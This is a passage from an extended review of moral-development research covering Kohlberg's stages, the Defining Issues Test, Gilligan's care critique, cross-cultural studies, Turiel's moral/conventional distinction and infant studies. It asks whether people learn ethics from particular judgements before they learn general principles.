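Kohlberg's defenders can also say that the interview measures competence, the best reasoning a person can produce, and that being drunk or having something to gain prevents people from using it. They would still have the competence, just as a man who adds up a restaurant bill wrongly late at night still knows how to add.

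This defence preserves the order of the stages, because people could acquire Stage 4 after Stage 3 and still fall back on Stage 2 when they want to drive home. But it gives up much of the idea that a stage organises all of a person's moral thinking. It also makes the Chicago results more limited as evidence of how people learn from moral conflicts in their own lives, where the interview predicts least.

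### Can people recognise a better reason?

Kohlberg claimed that the later stages are also better. Boom and colleagues point out that one habit of thought might follow another in all teenagers without being an improvement. They tested whether the later stages are better by asking 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to rank reasons.

Each participant read a dilemma and nine reasons for the same choice. The reasons came from the scoring manual and ranged from Stage 1 to Stage 5, including the transitions between stages. Participants had to rank them from simplistic to wise, whether or not they agreed with the choice. They did this three times, including twice with the Heinz story, once with reasons for stealing and once with reasons against it. The researchers kept the reasons in each set about the same length and found that the sentences in higher-stage reasons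 weren't significantly more complex.

Individual rankings varied a lot, but Kohlberg's ordering best fitted the participants as a whole. People agreed most about the lowest stages and least about the highest, and where agreement broke down depended on how developed the sample was. Boom and colleagues had predicted this, because they thought people can see what is wrong with ways of thinking they have left behind but have trouble ranking ones they haven't reached.

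The result makes it hard to argue that the stages are only a scorer's invention. It doesn't prove that the higher stages are morally better, since students may have learned at school which kinds of argument sound wise. It also doesn't show whether a given person goes through the stages in that order.

Boom and colleagues' explanation of how people reach a new stage resembles the generalisation claim, except that people generalise about their way of judging rather than their verdicts. They think the crucial step is to understand the structure of one's own thinking by "generalizing your previous thinking activities". Their example is someone at Stage 3 who judges by what his own group expects, and then realises that everybody else is probably doing the same with theirs. He sees that this can't settle disputes between groups, and starts to think about society as a whole.

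Cheryl Armon and Theo Dawson returned to the question of sequence by interviewing a wider range of people, from children to adults in old age, over 13 years. They found that people generally moved up in the expected order and that some were still developing well into adulthood.

Researchers also reanalysed interviews from several studies together, using a Rasch model, which places people and tasks on a single scale. If a person's level is θ and a task's difficulty is b, the chance that the person succeeds is

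P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Someone whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit above it has about a 73% chance. If moral reasoning develops in stages, people should bunch together at certain levels instead of being spread evenly along the scale, as they would be if it improved smoothly.

This analysis confirmed the order of the stages and supported the idea that they are distinct ways of reasoning. It also found evidence of another stage between Stages 3 and 4. This is a problem for the claim that there are exactly six stages, but it matters little for the more general claim that moral reasoning develops in a fixed order.

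### Ranking reasons on a questionnaire

Interviews are slow to score, and interviewees have to put their reasons into words. In the 1970s James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, developed the Defining Issues Test (DIT), in which people rate and rank ready-made considerations. The original version has six stories, including Heinz's, and takes 40 to 50 minutes, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*.

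Each story comes with 12 considerations. People rate how important each one is and then pick the four most important. The one they rank first earns 4 points, and the others earn 3, 2 and 1. The P-score is the percentage of these points that goes to postconventional considerations. One person's ranking for the Heinz story might look like this, with the considerations paraphrased:

| Rank | Consideration | Level | Points | Points towards P |
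|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What values should govern how people treat each other? | Postconventional | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Wouldn't any loving husband care enough to steal? | Conventional (Stage 3) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Is the law getting in the way of a more basic claim that everyone has? | Postconventional | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Will people go on upholding the community's laws? | Conventional (Stage 4) | 1 | 0 |

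She gets 6 of the 10 points, so her P-score for this story is 60%. If she gets 3, 0, 4, 5 and 2 on the other stories, she has 20 of 60 points and a P-score of 33%. Her opinion on whether Heinz should steal doesn't affect her score.

A person's choices on the test don't show whether she understood a consideration or picked it because it sounded impressive. Rest therefore included some items that sound impressive but mean nothing, and researchers discard the answers of people who choose too many of them.

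Kohlberg thought the method was too good to be true. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) recall him teasing them that it reminded him of alchemy. They reply that interviews have a bigger problem, because people can report what they think but are bad at reporting how they came to think it. They add that participants tend to sound like the researcher who interviews them. Kohlberg's participants sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, Gilligan's sounded like gender feminists, and other researchers' said they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all.

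Recognising a reason is also easier than producing one. Rest and colleagues compare it to picking out your telephone number from ten years ago in a list of five, which you may be able to do even if you couldn't recall the number. They think this is one reason postconventional thinking shows up more often on the DIT than in Kohlberg's interviews.

Researchers disagreed about whether DIT answers follow the order of the stages. A 1978 study by Mark Davison and colleagues found that they did, but its oldest participants were seminary students and doctoral students in moral philosophy. *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* (Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, 1984) repeated the study with 234 people, and its oldest group were mostly graduate students in education. It found no clear ordering, and the oldest group's average position on the scale was almost identical to the youngest group's.

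Their results were less chaotic than this suggests. The test divided Stage 5 into two parts, giving six scores in all. Five were in the right order, although those for Stages 3, 4 and the first part of 5 were close together. The second part of Stage 5 scored lowest, below Stage 2. Hofmann and colleagues thought it more prudent to doubt the DIT than Kohlberg's theory. A much larger analysis, *Stages of moral judgment development*, later applied item response theory, which includes the Rasch model, to 55,319 completed tests and found that the stages fitted the expected order well. That is better evidence about the DIT as a whole than 234 tests can give, but it concerns which considerations people find important and doesn't follow anyone over time.

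### Schemas instead of stages

After 25 years of work with the DIT, Rest and his colleagues gave up strict stages but kept Kohlberg's broad direction of development. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) describe three "schemas", which are general structures of knowledge that people use to make sense of new situations:

- **Personal interest** combines Stages 2 and 3. People consider what everyone involved stands to gain or lose, including those they care about.
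- **Maintaining norms** comes from Stage 4. People think a society needs clear rules that apply to everybody, and that without them there would be disorder.
- **Postconventional** combines Stages 5 and 6. People base obligations on ideals that a community can share and that are open to debate.

Kohlberg had pictured people moving up one stage at a time. Rest and his colleagues think that people use several schemas at once and come to rely more on the later ones. A teenager might use the personal interest schema in most of her judgements and the maintaining norms schema in a few, and ten years later the proportions might be reversed. If this view is right, Krebs and Denton's findings about drinkers are not very surprising.

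Rest and colleagues dropped some of Kohlberg's other commitments too. They treat similarity between cultures as a question for research. They apply the theory mainly to questions about how a society should organise itself, such as who should have power, and say it has less to offer on everyday matters like loyalty to friends. The DIT requires the reading ability of a 12-year-old, so they don't claim it shows how children develop.

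Schemas are closer to the generalisation claim than Kohlberg's stages are. In their 1999 article, Rest and colleagues say that people form schemas by noticing similarities and recurrences in their experience. A girl who has seen many quarrels end when somebody consulted the rules might come to expect that rules prevent quarrels. But her experience includes being told things and watching other people, as well as judging cases. Rest and colleagues also took this account of how schemas form from general psychology, and ranking considerations on a questionnaire doesn't test it.

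They do give an example of adults who agreed about cases first. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin served with ten others on a US commission that drew up guidelines for research on human beings. The members could agree on particular cases but not on which principles justified their judgements. Toulmin concluded that people build a shared morality much as judges build the common law.

The commissioners are a good example of people judging cases without a shared principle, but each may have had his own from the start. According to Rest and colleagues, critics impressed by arguments like Toulmin's complained that Kohlberg's stages were too deductive.

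### What the interviews show about the order claim

The Chicago study supports the order claim if "principle" has Kohlberg's narrow meaning. A boy of 10 can say whether Heinz should steal the drug, and a few such boys first give postconventional reasons in their twenties or later. Rest's point about recognition does not undermine this, because the order claim is about when people can state principles, and an interview is a reasonable way to find that out. But his point does mean that a principle might influence someone's judgements for years before he can put it into words.

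If "principle" includes simple rules such as "don't steal", the study can't show whether particular judgements or principles come first. The youngest boys were already 10 and had been making moral judgements and hearing rules from adults for years, so any period in which they had verdicts but no rules was long over. The boys gave a verdict on Heinz before a reason, but the interviewer asked for them in that order, so this isn't evidence that judgements come first.

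The interviews provide even less evidence of where the boys' principles came from. Kohlberg and his colleagues recorded how the boys' reasons changed but didn't control which conflicts they met between interviews. A man who spoke of equal rights at 30 might have worked the idea out from arguments with his brothers or picked it up in a college course, and his stage score would be the same either way.

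## Tests with women and in other cultures

Kohlberg based his stages on interviews with boys in two Chicago suburbs, so they may not describe other people. Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with him at Harvard, questioned whether they described women, and the anthropologist Richard Shweder questioned whether they described Hindus in eastern India. Both thought Kohlberg had mistaken one kind of moral maturity for the only kind. Gilligan's criticism bears more directly on learning from particular judgements, because she thought mature people might focus more on the details of a case, whereas Kohlberg seemed to expect the opposite.

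### Women deciding about a pregnancy

Gilligan wanted to study people who faced real moral choices. She first planned to interview students facing the Vietnam draft, as Larrabee (1993) recounts in *An Ethic of Care*, a collection of papers on the dispute. Then Richard Nixon ended the draft, and in 1973 the Supreme Court legalised abortion. Gilligan instead interviewed 29 women who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy.

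Someone who hears the Heinz story is told what the conflict is. The pregnant women had to say for themselves what the moral problem was. Gilligan (1985), in the essay *In a Different Voice*, explains that she could therefore take her categories from the women's own thinking. (Her 1982 book has the same title.) She described three levels:

1. A woman thinks about her own survival. She may later come to see this as selfish.
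2. She thinks being good means looking after others, even at her own expense, and she hopes they will accept her for it. She may then start to wonder whether it is honest to leave herself out.
3. She tries to avoid hurting anyone, herself included, and thinks everybody has an obligation to care.

Gilligan called this way of thinking a care orientation. Someone thinking about care asks who will get hurt and how to keep people from abandoning one another. Gilligan contrasted this with the justice orientation she found in Kohlberg's theory, where the question is whose claim is stronger.

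Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scale treats the second question as a less mature version of the first. He had defined the good at Stage 3 as what pleases or helps others, so the qualities people usually praise in women put them in the middle of the scale. She traced this to an old assumption in developmental psychology that growing up involves a "progressive freeing of thought from contextual constraints".

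Her best-known example is a pair of 11-year-olds, Amy and Jake. Jake called the Heinz dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans" and solved it by ranking life above property. Amy worried about what would happen to the couple if Heinz went to jail, and thought he and the druggist should keep talking. Her answers scored about a stage lower than Jake's. In her reply to critics, Gilligan added that at 15 both children could see the dilemma both ways. Amy went up a full stage because she could now solve it as a problem of justice, but Jake got no credit for having learned to think about the feelings and circumstances of the two men.

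This is a good criticism of the scoring, but it doesn't show that people with a care orientation don't use general standards. Gilligan asked students at Radcliffe, then Harvard's college for women, what morality meant to them, and one replied that her "main moral principle is not hurting other people", which is a very general standard. Gilligan also says that her sequence runs from an egocentric view through a societal one to a universal one, as Kohlberg's does. So she disagrees with Kohlberg about which general concern is the mature one, and about how many details a person should consider before applying it.

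There is little evidence for Gilligan's three levels. Lawrence Walker, a psychologist whose 1984 review Larrabee reprints, complained that she had offered only anecdotes. He argued that a claim about a sequence needs a study that follows people over time, compares ages or tries to produce the change. Bill Puka, a philosopher, points out that none of the women in Gilligan's studies went through all three levels. He suggests that the levels are ways women cope with men who reject or dominate them, and that an adult woman may switch among the levels as her circumstances change.

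### Do women score lower than men?

If Kohlberg's scale penalises a way of thinking more common in women, women should score lower than men. Walker collected the studies in which both sexes took Kohlberg's interview, 108 samples in all.

| Age group | Samples | People | Samples with a reported difference | Who was usually ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and younger adolescents | 41 | 2,879 | 6 | Girls |
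| Older adolescents and students | 46 | 3,901 | 10 | Men |
| Adults | 21 | 1,223 | 4 | Men |

Men or boys scored clearly higher in only eight of the 108 samples, and the gaps were small. In several of the adult studies that found a gap, the men and women also led very different lives. In Constance Holstein's study, the men averaged 409 and the women 366 on the moral maturity scale, a gap of less than half a stage, but nearly all the men had careers and only 6% of the women had jobs.

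Walker also combined the results statistically. He turned each study's result into a standard score Z, which is zero if the sexes did equally well, and calculated

Z(overall) = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₖ) / √k,

where k is the number of results. The answer was 0.73 in favour of males. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 23% of the time, so he concluded that there was no reliable difference.

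This calculation could hide differences between the sexes. Many researchers had reported only that they found no difference, and Walker entered a zero for each of them, which pulls the total towards zero if there were small differences they didn't report. He also combined all the ages, so girls who were ahead at 12 could cancel out men who were ahead at 40.

Diana Baumrind, whose data Walker had used, objected to this and to his statistics. She reanalysed her interviews with 303 well-educated parents in the San Francisco area and found that the fathers scored higher overall. Men scored higher among parents with at least a master's degree, while women scored higher among those with two years of college or less, though that group included only six men. Even these results gave little support to the idea that women get stuck at Stage 3, since the surplus of women was at Stage 4.

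Walker thought differences in education and work might explain the gap between the sexes in some studies. Baumrind replied that having a job made no difference to the scores of the women in her study, and that adjusting for education begs the question. A person with a higher degree has absorbed the values of educated Western society, and she suspected that Kohlberg's scale measured those values. If she is right, adjusting for education hides the bias the researcher is looking for.

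Gilligan was partly right about the older scoring. When Holstein rescored her interviews with a later manual, the most common stage among the women rose from 3 to 4, while the men's stayed at 4. Walker reports that Anne Colby, who led the work on the new manual, expected it to stop underrating women who talked about love and relationships. The change helps Kohlberg's later theory, but it also means that for years his researchers had scored some people's concern for others as immaturity.

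### Who talks about care, and when

Gilligan said that reviews of Kohlberg scores missed her point. She had herself twice reported no sex difference on his measure. She argued that educated women can reason about justice when an interviewer asks them to, but might not choose to see a problem that way on their own.

*Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, a meta-analysis that Jaffee and Hyde published in 2000, combined studies of how much women and men used care and justice reasoning. It reported the gap between the sexes as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Women used care reasoning more (d = 0.28), and men used justice reasoning more (d = 0.19). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 means that the average woman uses care reasoning more than about 61% of men do, compared with 50% if the sexes didn't differ. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that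 the results didn't strongly support the idea that care reasoning is used mainly by women and justice reasoning mainly by men.

The difference between the sexes is real but small, and it seems to depend a good deal on the problem. Wark, in *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma*, asked 110 undergraduates about standard dilemmas and about conflicts from their own lives. Women used more care reasoning than men only when describing a personal conflict. Kay Johnston, one of Gilligan's students, gave 60 children Aesop's fables and found that both boys and girls could solve them using either care or justice, though their preferences varied by sex and by fable. Donenberg and Hoffman, in *Gender differences in moral development*, found that girls favoured care while boys used care and justice about equally.

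A similar gap exists in moral sensitivity, roughly the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) combined 19 studies and found that women scored higher by an average of 0.25. Kohlberg's interview can't measure this ability because the interviewer has already pointed out the moral problem.

If the same person thinks about care in one case and justice in another, something about the case must prompt the choice. That fits the idea that people respond to particulars, but we can't infer from it whether they learned either concern from particulars.

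### Going back to the particulars

Gilligan also challenged Kohlberg on a point that had little to do with sex. John Murphy and Gilligan (1980) followed 26 undergraduates into adulthood and scored them with Kohlberg's revised manual. The revision had removed most of the apparent regressions among Kohlberg's own participants, but a substantial share of these students still seemed to regress. Murphy and Gilligan thought many of them had matured in a way that the manual didn't measure.

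Murphy and Gilligan distinguished two kinds of postconventional thinking. A "formal" thinker settles a dilemma by applying a principle he considers absolute. A "contextual" thinker also has principles, but has found that they don't settle his actual conflicts, so he looks again at how the choice would affect the people involved. Murphy and Gilligan judged the students by whether they could commit to a view while accepting that other views were reasonable, and found that those who had fallen on Kohlberg's scale had advanced by this measure.

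Suppose a woman says at 20 that Heinz should steal the drug because life comes before property, and considers the question settled. By 27 she has had to decide whether to move her father into a nursing home against his wishes. Asked about Heinz again, she wants to know whether his wife would want him to risk prison, how likely the drug is to work, and who would look after his wife if he were caught. A scorer might find less evidence of a principle in her answer at 27 than at 20, although her moral reasoning may not have got any worse.

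Kohlberg replied that principles and attention to context don't conflict. In Walker's summary, he held that someone with principles can respond to aspects of a situation that someone bound by rules has to ignore. This seems right. Someone following the rule "don't steal" needs to know only whether taking the drug would be theft, but giving equal respect to everyone involved requires finding out what each of them stands to lose.

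But the reply doesn't justify the scores. If principled people are supposed to attend to context, and the manual gives some of them lower scores when they attend to it more, then the manual is wrong by Kohlberg's own account. The more serious weakness in Murphy and Gilligan's argument is the sample of twenty-six students who had gone to college together. It can show that such a change happens, but not how common it is, and some of the students may simply have become less sure of themselves.

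Both sides, then, think particulars still matter as people develop morally. Kohlberg thought that good principles help a person see which particulars to look for. Murphy and Gilligan thought that adults who already have principles learn from particular choices how little those principles settle. Both views are compatible with the claim that people learn ethics from particular judgements first, since these students had been judging cases since childhood. But both count against the idea that cases are only a means of learning principles, and that a person who has the principles no longer needs the cases.

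### Other countries

Some differences that researchers attributed to sex look more like differences between communities. The anthropologist Carol Stack, whose essay Larrabee includes, studied black Americans who had moved back to the South and found that men and women shared a morality that was highly sensitive to context. In Israel, boys scored higher than girls in a sample from a Muslim Arab community where women had traditionally had little schooling or say in decisions, but teenage boys and girls born on a kibbutz did not differ significantly.

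Kohlberg assumed that the same stages would appear in the same order everywhere. John Snarey tested this in a 1985 review of 45 studies from 27 countries and found good support for the order. In the studies that followed the same people for years, including ones in Turkey and Israel, hardly anyone skipped a stage or moved down. Researchers found preconventional and conventional reasoning almost everywhere they looked.

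Postconventional reasoning, however, was rare in every country. A few people used it in nearly all the urban and middle-class samples, Western or not, but nobody did in the samples from tribal and village societies. Snarey thought the manual was partly to blame. Some kibbutz members, for example, defended their choices by appealing to the equality and happiness of the whole community, and the manual had few model answers of that kind.

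Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also concluded that the available data met the criteria for a strict sequence of stages across cultures. In 2007 John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 more recent studies from 23 countries, and again found that people's reasons generally changed in the expected order between childhood and late adolescence. These studies used a questionnaire that Gibbs had helped design. It has no scores above Stage 4, so the review strengthens the case for the lower stages but can't show where postconventional reasoning is missing.

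Gibbs's questionnaire also contains no dilemmas. It asks how important it is for people to do things such as keep promises to their friends or tell the truth, and then asks why. Children are therefore giving reasons for general standards from the first question, and their reasons still develop in roughly Kohlberg's order. Since this order appears without any mention of particular cases, it can hardly be a progression from cases to principles.

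### One tradition at the top?

In a passage that Baumrind quotes, Kohlberg and his colleagues attributed the absence of postconventional reasoning in preindustrial societies to their simpler social structure and to populations with "little or no formal education". A villager who settles disputes face to face has less need for a theory of what laws are for. Shweder argued instead that the top stages describe the morality of secular, liberal Westerners, and that people from other traditions can think just as deeply without sounding like them.

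In *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) compared families from Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in the Indian state of Orissa, with families from Hyde Park, the university neighbourhood in Chicago. The Indian families were either Brahmans, the priestly caste, or "Untouchables", who are at the bottom of the caste order. The researchers interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13.

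The interviewers described acts that break a local norm and asked how serious each one was, and whether it would be all right if most people wanted to allow it. In one case, a widow eats fish several times a week. A Hyde Park parent sees this as a matter of diet, but many people in Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong because they believed such food would arouse her sexually and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Brahman children thought it even worse for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death.

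Many of the Indian participants said these acts would be wrong whatever the majority wanted. This is a problem for Kohlberg, who thought people first understand obligations as a matter of social agreement (Stages 3 and 4) and only later, if ever, as something deeper. People in Bhubaneswar seemed to have the deeper idea from early childhood. Kohlberg could plausibly answer that a five-year-old who thinks a rule can't be changed is at Stage 1, but that answer is much less plausible for an educated Brahman who can explain how the rule fits into a moral order that no human being created.

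Kohlberg generally answered that disagreements about fish and funerals concern the content of moral judgements rather than their form. He also denied that he was ranking cultures or people. According to Baumrind, he distinguished people's worth, which is equal, from the adequacy of their judgement.

The first part of this answer works for the lower stages. A Brahman boy and a Chicago boy who are both afraid of punishment reason alike, even if they fear being punished for different acts. The answer works less well near the top, because Stage 5 is defined by individual rights and social agreements, which some traditions value more than others. Stage 6 adds to the problem, because Kohlberg and his colleagues acknowledged that they had constructed it from the writings of a small sample that was "elite in the sense of its formal philosophic training". The evidence therefore favours Kohlberg up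 to about Stage 4 and Shweder above it.

Shweder's account can wrongly suggest that everyone in a culture agrees. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb describes researchers who criticised this way of describing cultures and found that people in Western and non-Western societies alike value both independence and dependence on others.

Shweder and his colleagues also proposed a different account of where moral standards come from, which they called a social communication theory. For example, a small child runs up to his mother while she is menstruating, and she tells him not to touch her because she is unclean. Through repeated scenes like this, the child learns that some kinds of contact pollute. He learns from particular events, but his mother supplies the verdict and much of the standard. The generalisation claim requires him to judge particular cases himself first, which he need not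 do here. Interviews with children of different ages can't establish that he learned the rule this way, though it would be hard to explain how he could have worked it out alone.

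## Young children's judgements about moral and conventional rules

To find out whether particular judgements or general standards come first, researchers need to study younger children than Kohlberg did and ask simpler questions than the one about Heinz. The American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed such questions from the mid-1970s. According to Macmillan's *8.4 Children's Moral Values*, Turiel had worked with Kohlberg, first as a graduate student and later as a professor at Harvard.

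### Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

Turiel distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. A moral rule, such as "don't hit", protects people from harm, injustice or the violation of their rights. A conventional rule, such as "don't talk in class until the teacher calls on you", helps a group run smoothly and could easily have been different. Social domain theory is the view that children distinguish between these two kinds of rule from an early age.

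To test this, a researcher describes a simple act, such as pushing somebody off a swing, and asks a series of questions. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Is it wrong, and how bad is it?
- Would it be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher said it was all right?
- Would it be wrong in another school or another country?
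- Why is it wrong?

Asking whether an act would be wrong elsewhere, or without a rule against it, shows whether a child is applying a general standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that, for the philosopher R. M. Hare, a universalisable rule can't contain anybody's name. A girl who says that nobody may hit anybody at any school has such a rule, but if she objects only to Tom hitting her this morning, she has judged one event.

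Judith Smetana studied three- and four-year-olds in 1981. According to Hardecker's summary in *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* (2016), children of this age think that harming someone (by hitting, for example) is more serious and deserves more punishment than merely breaking a rule (by eating in class, for example). They also think that whether harm is wrong depends less on the setting or on whether a rule exists. More than 100 studies have found some capacity for moral judgement in preschoolers, according to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if teachers or parents allow it, "because it hurts", but they think it's fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees.

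Children also act on the distinction. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites experiments in which three-year-olds enforced moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group.

This is awkward for Kohlberg, who thought that small children reason first from obedience and punishment (Stage 1) and then from self-interest (Stage 2). A three-year-old who says hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it isn't deferring to the teacher, and the reason "because it hurts" doesn't mention punishment or favours. Macmillan's textbook goes further, saying Turiel found that children pass from Stage 4 to Stage 5 in early childhood. That seems too strong, because people at Stage 5 can explain which rights a law has to respect, and a child who says that hitting hurts hasn't shown that ability.

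Kohlberg also set a harder problem. Heinz has to choose between obeying the law and saving his wife, whereas there is no good reason to push a child off a swing. A child might know that hurting people is wrong and still answer by talking about jail when two considerations conflict. So Smetana's result counts against Kohlberg's account of what small children think makes an act wrong, but we can't infer much from it about how they learn to handle dilemmas.

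Not every study finds the distinction at this age. In *No Fair!*, four-year-olds judged whether various acts would be all right if the teacher allowed them. They said the act would still be wrong in 70% of answers about moral violations, 68% about unequal sharing and 64% about conventional violations. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study of four-year-olds found much the same. The answers look more like those of the young children Piaget studied, who treated rules as fixed.

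Which result is right makes little difference to the claim that people learn ethics from particular judgements first. If four-year-olds refuse to let a teacher suspend any rule, they are applying general standards more rigidly than Turiel thought, rather than judging case by case.

### Harm that the rules permit

Domain theorists concluded that people everywhere treat harm, injustice and violations of rights as wrong regardless of what any authority says, and treat all other breaches of rules as conventional. Kelly and colleagues list several earlier studies that cast doubt on the second claim. Poorer participants in Brazil and the United States thought cleaning a toilet with the national flag was a serious moral wrong, even in private. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the "moral" answers about calling a teacher by his first name. The widow in Bhubaneswar who eats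 fish is a similar case.

A domain theorist can reply that these people see harm where the researcher sees none, such as the offence to the widow's dead husband. Royzman (2011) describes some support for this. Whether adults saw harm in spitting at the dinner table or in incest between siblings was a better predictor of whether they moralised the act than how bad it made them feel.

Kelly and colleagues challenged the part about harm. They pointed out that researchers had asked only about the kinds of harm children do to one another in a schoolyard, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. They put a wider range of stories online, and 1,635 adults each read two versions of one story. In one of the stories, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other.

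| Harmful act | Said it was OK when permitted | Said it was OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in training commandos | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many participants also thought it had been acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, but not in 2004. In most of the stories, people's answers depended on which version they read first. Kelly and colleagues weren't sure how to interpret this order effect, but it's hard to explain if each person was simply applying a fixed rule.

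Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised this argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. One problem with the argument is that a participant who accepted the spanking when it was legal may have thought it was fair punishment, not wrong in itself. He would then object to the illegal spanking because the teacher broke the law and disobeyed her principal. Authority determines whether she was disobedient, but it doesn't follow that he would accept harm he considers unjust if an authority permitted it.

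This reply saves domain theory by narrowing it from harm to unjust harm. But the theory would become true by definition if "unjust" came to mean only "what people condemn whatever the authorities say". To avoid this, researchers would have to ask participants separately whether the spanking was unfair to the boy and whether a law could make it acceptable.

This study tested adults, so it doesn't show how three-year-olds think. Even if Kelly and colleagues are right, people may still be judging by general standards. "Teachers may spank pupils where the law allows it" includes a condition but still covers every teacher and every pupil.

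### A rule from one action

Researchers disagree about where three-year-olds get the general standards they apply. Turiel and his followers think children construct the distinction between moral and conventional rules by interacting with other people. Some philosophers think that knowledge of the distinction is innate. Shaun Nichols proposed that children learn the content of all rules from others but are born with a tendency to be upset by certain consequences, such as someone's suffering, and so treat the rules against causing them as special. All three views can explain why a three-year-old says that hitting is wrong everywhere, so children's answers to Turiel's questions don't show which view is right.

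Experiments can at least show how much a child needs to see before assuming there is a rule. In earlier ones, an adult had taught three-year-olds a game, often with words like "This is how it's done", and the children then corrected a puppet who played it differently. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, left out the teaching. A typical trial went like this:

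1. The puppet goes to sleep. A woman rummages in a bag, finds a piece of bark and a hooked branch, laughs in surprise and uses the branch to pull the bark towards her.
2. The child gets a turn with the bark and the branch.
3. The puppet wakes up and moves the bark in a slightly different way, by standing the branch on top of it.

The researchers recorded whether the child protested. They ran two experiments, each with 48 children aged 36 to 40 months, and gave each child four trials with different objects. A third of the children saw the woman say "Look!" and demonstrate the action. Another third saw a stranger do it on purpose at a nearby table, without paying attention to them. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" In the second experiment, the objects were junk that an adult had just thrown into a rubbish bag, so that the children would not think they were parts of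 a game. The table gives the average number of trials, out of four, in which a child protested.

| Experiment | Shown to the child | Done on purpose by a stranger | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the woman's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested more after deliberate actions than after accidents, and whether the woman had been showing them anything made no reliable difference. So the children weren't just objecting to any change from what they had seen. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who see a rule where there isn't one.

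The protest rates were low, though. Even when the woman showed them what to do, children objected in only about two trials out of five, and in one out of five with the stranger's junk. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to speak up. They also counted more than explicit remarks about right and wrong as protest, including "Not like this!" and silently showing the puppet the original action. Some of these children may only have been trying to help.

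If the interpretation is right, it is a problem for the idea that children slowly accumulate judgements until a principle emerges. These children went straight from one example of what the woman did to a rule about what everyone should do. The example wasn't a judgement, because nobody had said or implied that her way was correct.

One example also fits a huge number of rules. "Pull the bark with the hook", "pull things only at this table" and "laugh before you touch bark" all match what the woman did. A child who objects to the puppet's technique, but not to its failure to laugh, must already have some idea of which features of an action matter. The accident condition suggests that one such idea is that people who do something on purpose are showing how it is done. Children have this expectation before they see the example, whether they were born with it or learned it from earlier experience.

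The experiments show that the number of cases can be a poor guide to how readily children generalise, and that children can quickly generalise to a rule nobody holds. But this evidence doesn't refute the generalisation claim for moral principles. Pulling bark is harmless and arbitrary, so any rule about it would be a convention, and children may need many quarrels and tears to work out what counts as unfair. Schmidt and colleagues also say that children can't be reading a rule into every deliberate action they see.

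### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-old infants a wooden figure with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers then offered the infants both characters, all 12 of the younger ones and 14 of the 16 older ones reached for the helper. Many people took this to mean that babies evaluate how others behave before anyone could have taught them a rule about it.

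A much larger study did not find the preference. ManyBabies, a network of infant researchers, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and reported the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants and could use the data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49% of those who watched the climber chose the helper, as we would expect if they chose at random. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than the original study suggested, appears later or doesn't exist.

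The new study tested only the hill scene, so infants might still show a preference in other situations. Even then, reaching for a toy isn't the same as judging that the other toy did something wrong. But a reliable preference would have been the most natural evidence that children go through a period of evaluating particular acts without having any general standard, and researchers can no longer rely on it.

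### Using a standard and stating it

Children can use a standard without saying what it is. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments*, preschoolers explained to another child why they had punished someone. When the offender had broken an arbitrary rule about tidying up, they mostly stated the rule, such as "He must put yellow toys in the yellow box". When he had stolen, they mostly just said "He stole".

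"He stole" is a reason only if stealing is wrong, so these children were relying on a general standard they didn't mention. They probably thought the other child knew that standard. The answers about yellow toys show that they could state a simple rule when they needed to. A researcher who waits for children to volunteer their moral rules will therefore conclude that children acquire those rules later than they do.

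Children learn to defend a standard after they learn to apply it. A four-year-old who says "He stole" would probably struggle to explain why property matters, or what Heinz should do when his wife's life depends on taking someone else's property. The claim that particular judgements come first is true of this ability to defend standards, which is close to what Kohlberg's interviews measure. But many adults can't state the rules they follow either, so children may already have a standard they can't yet explain.

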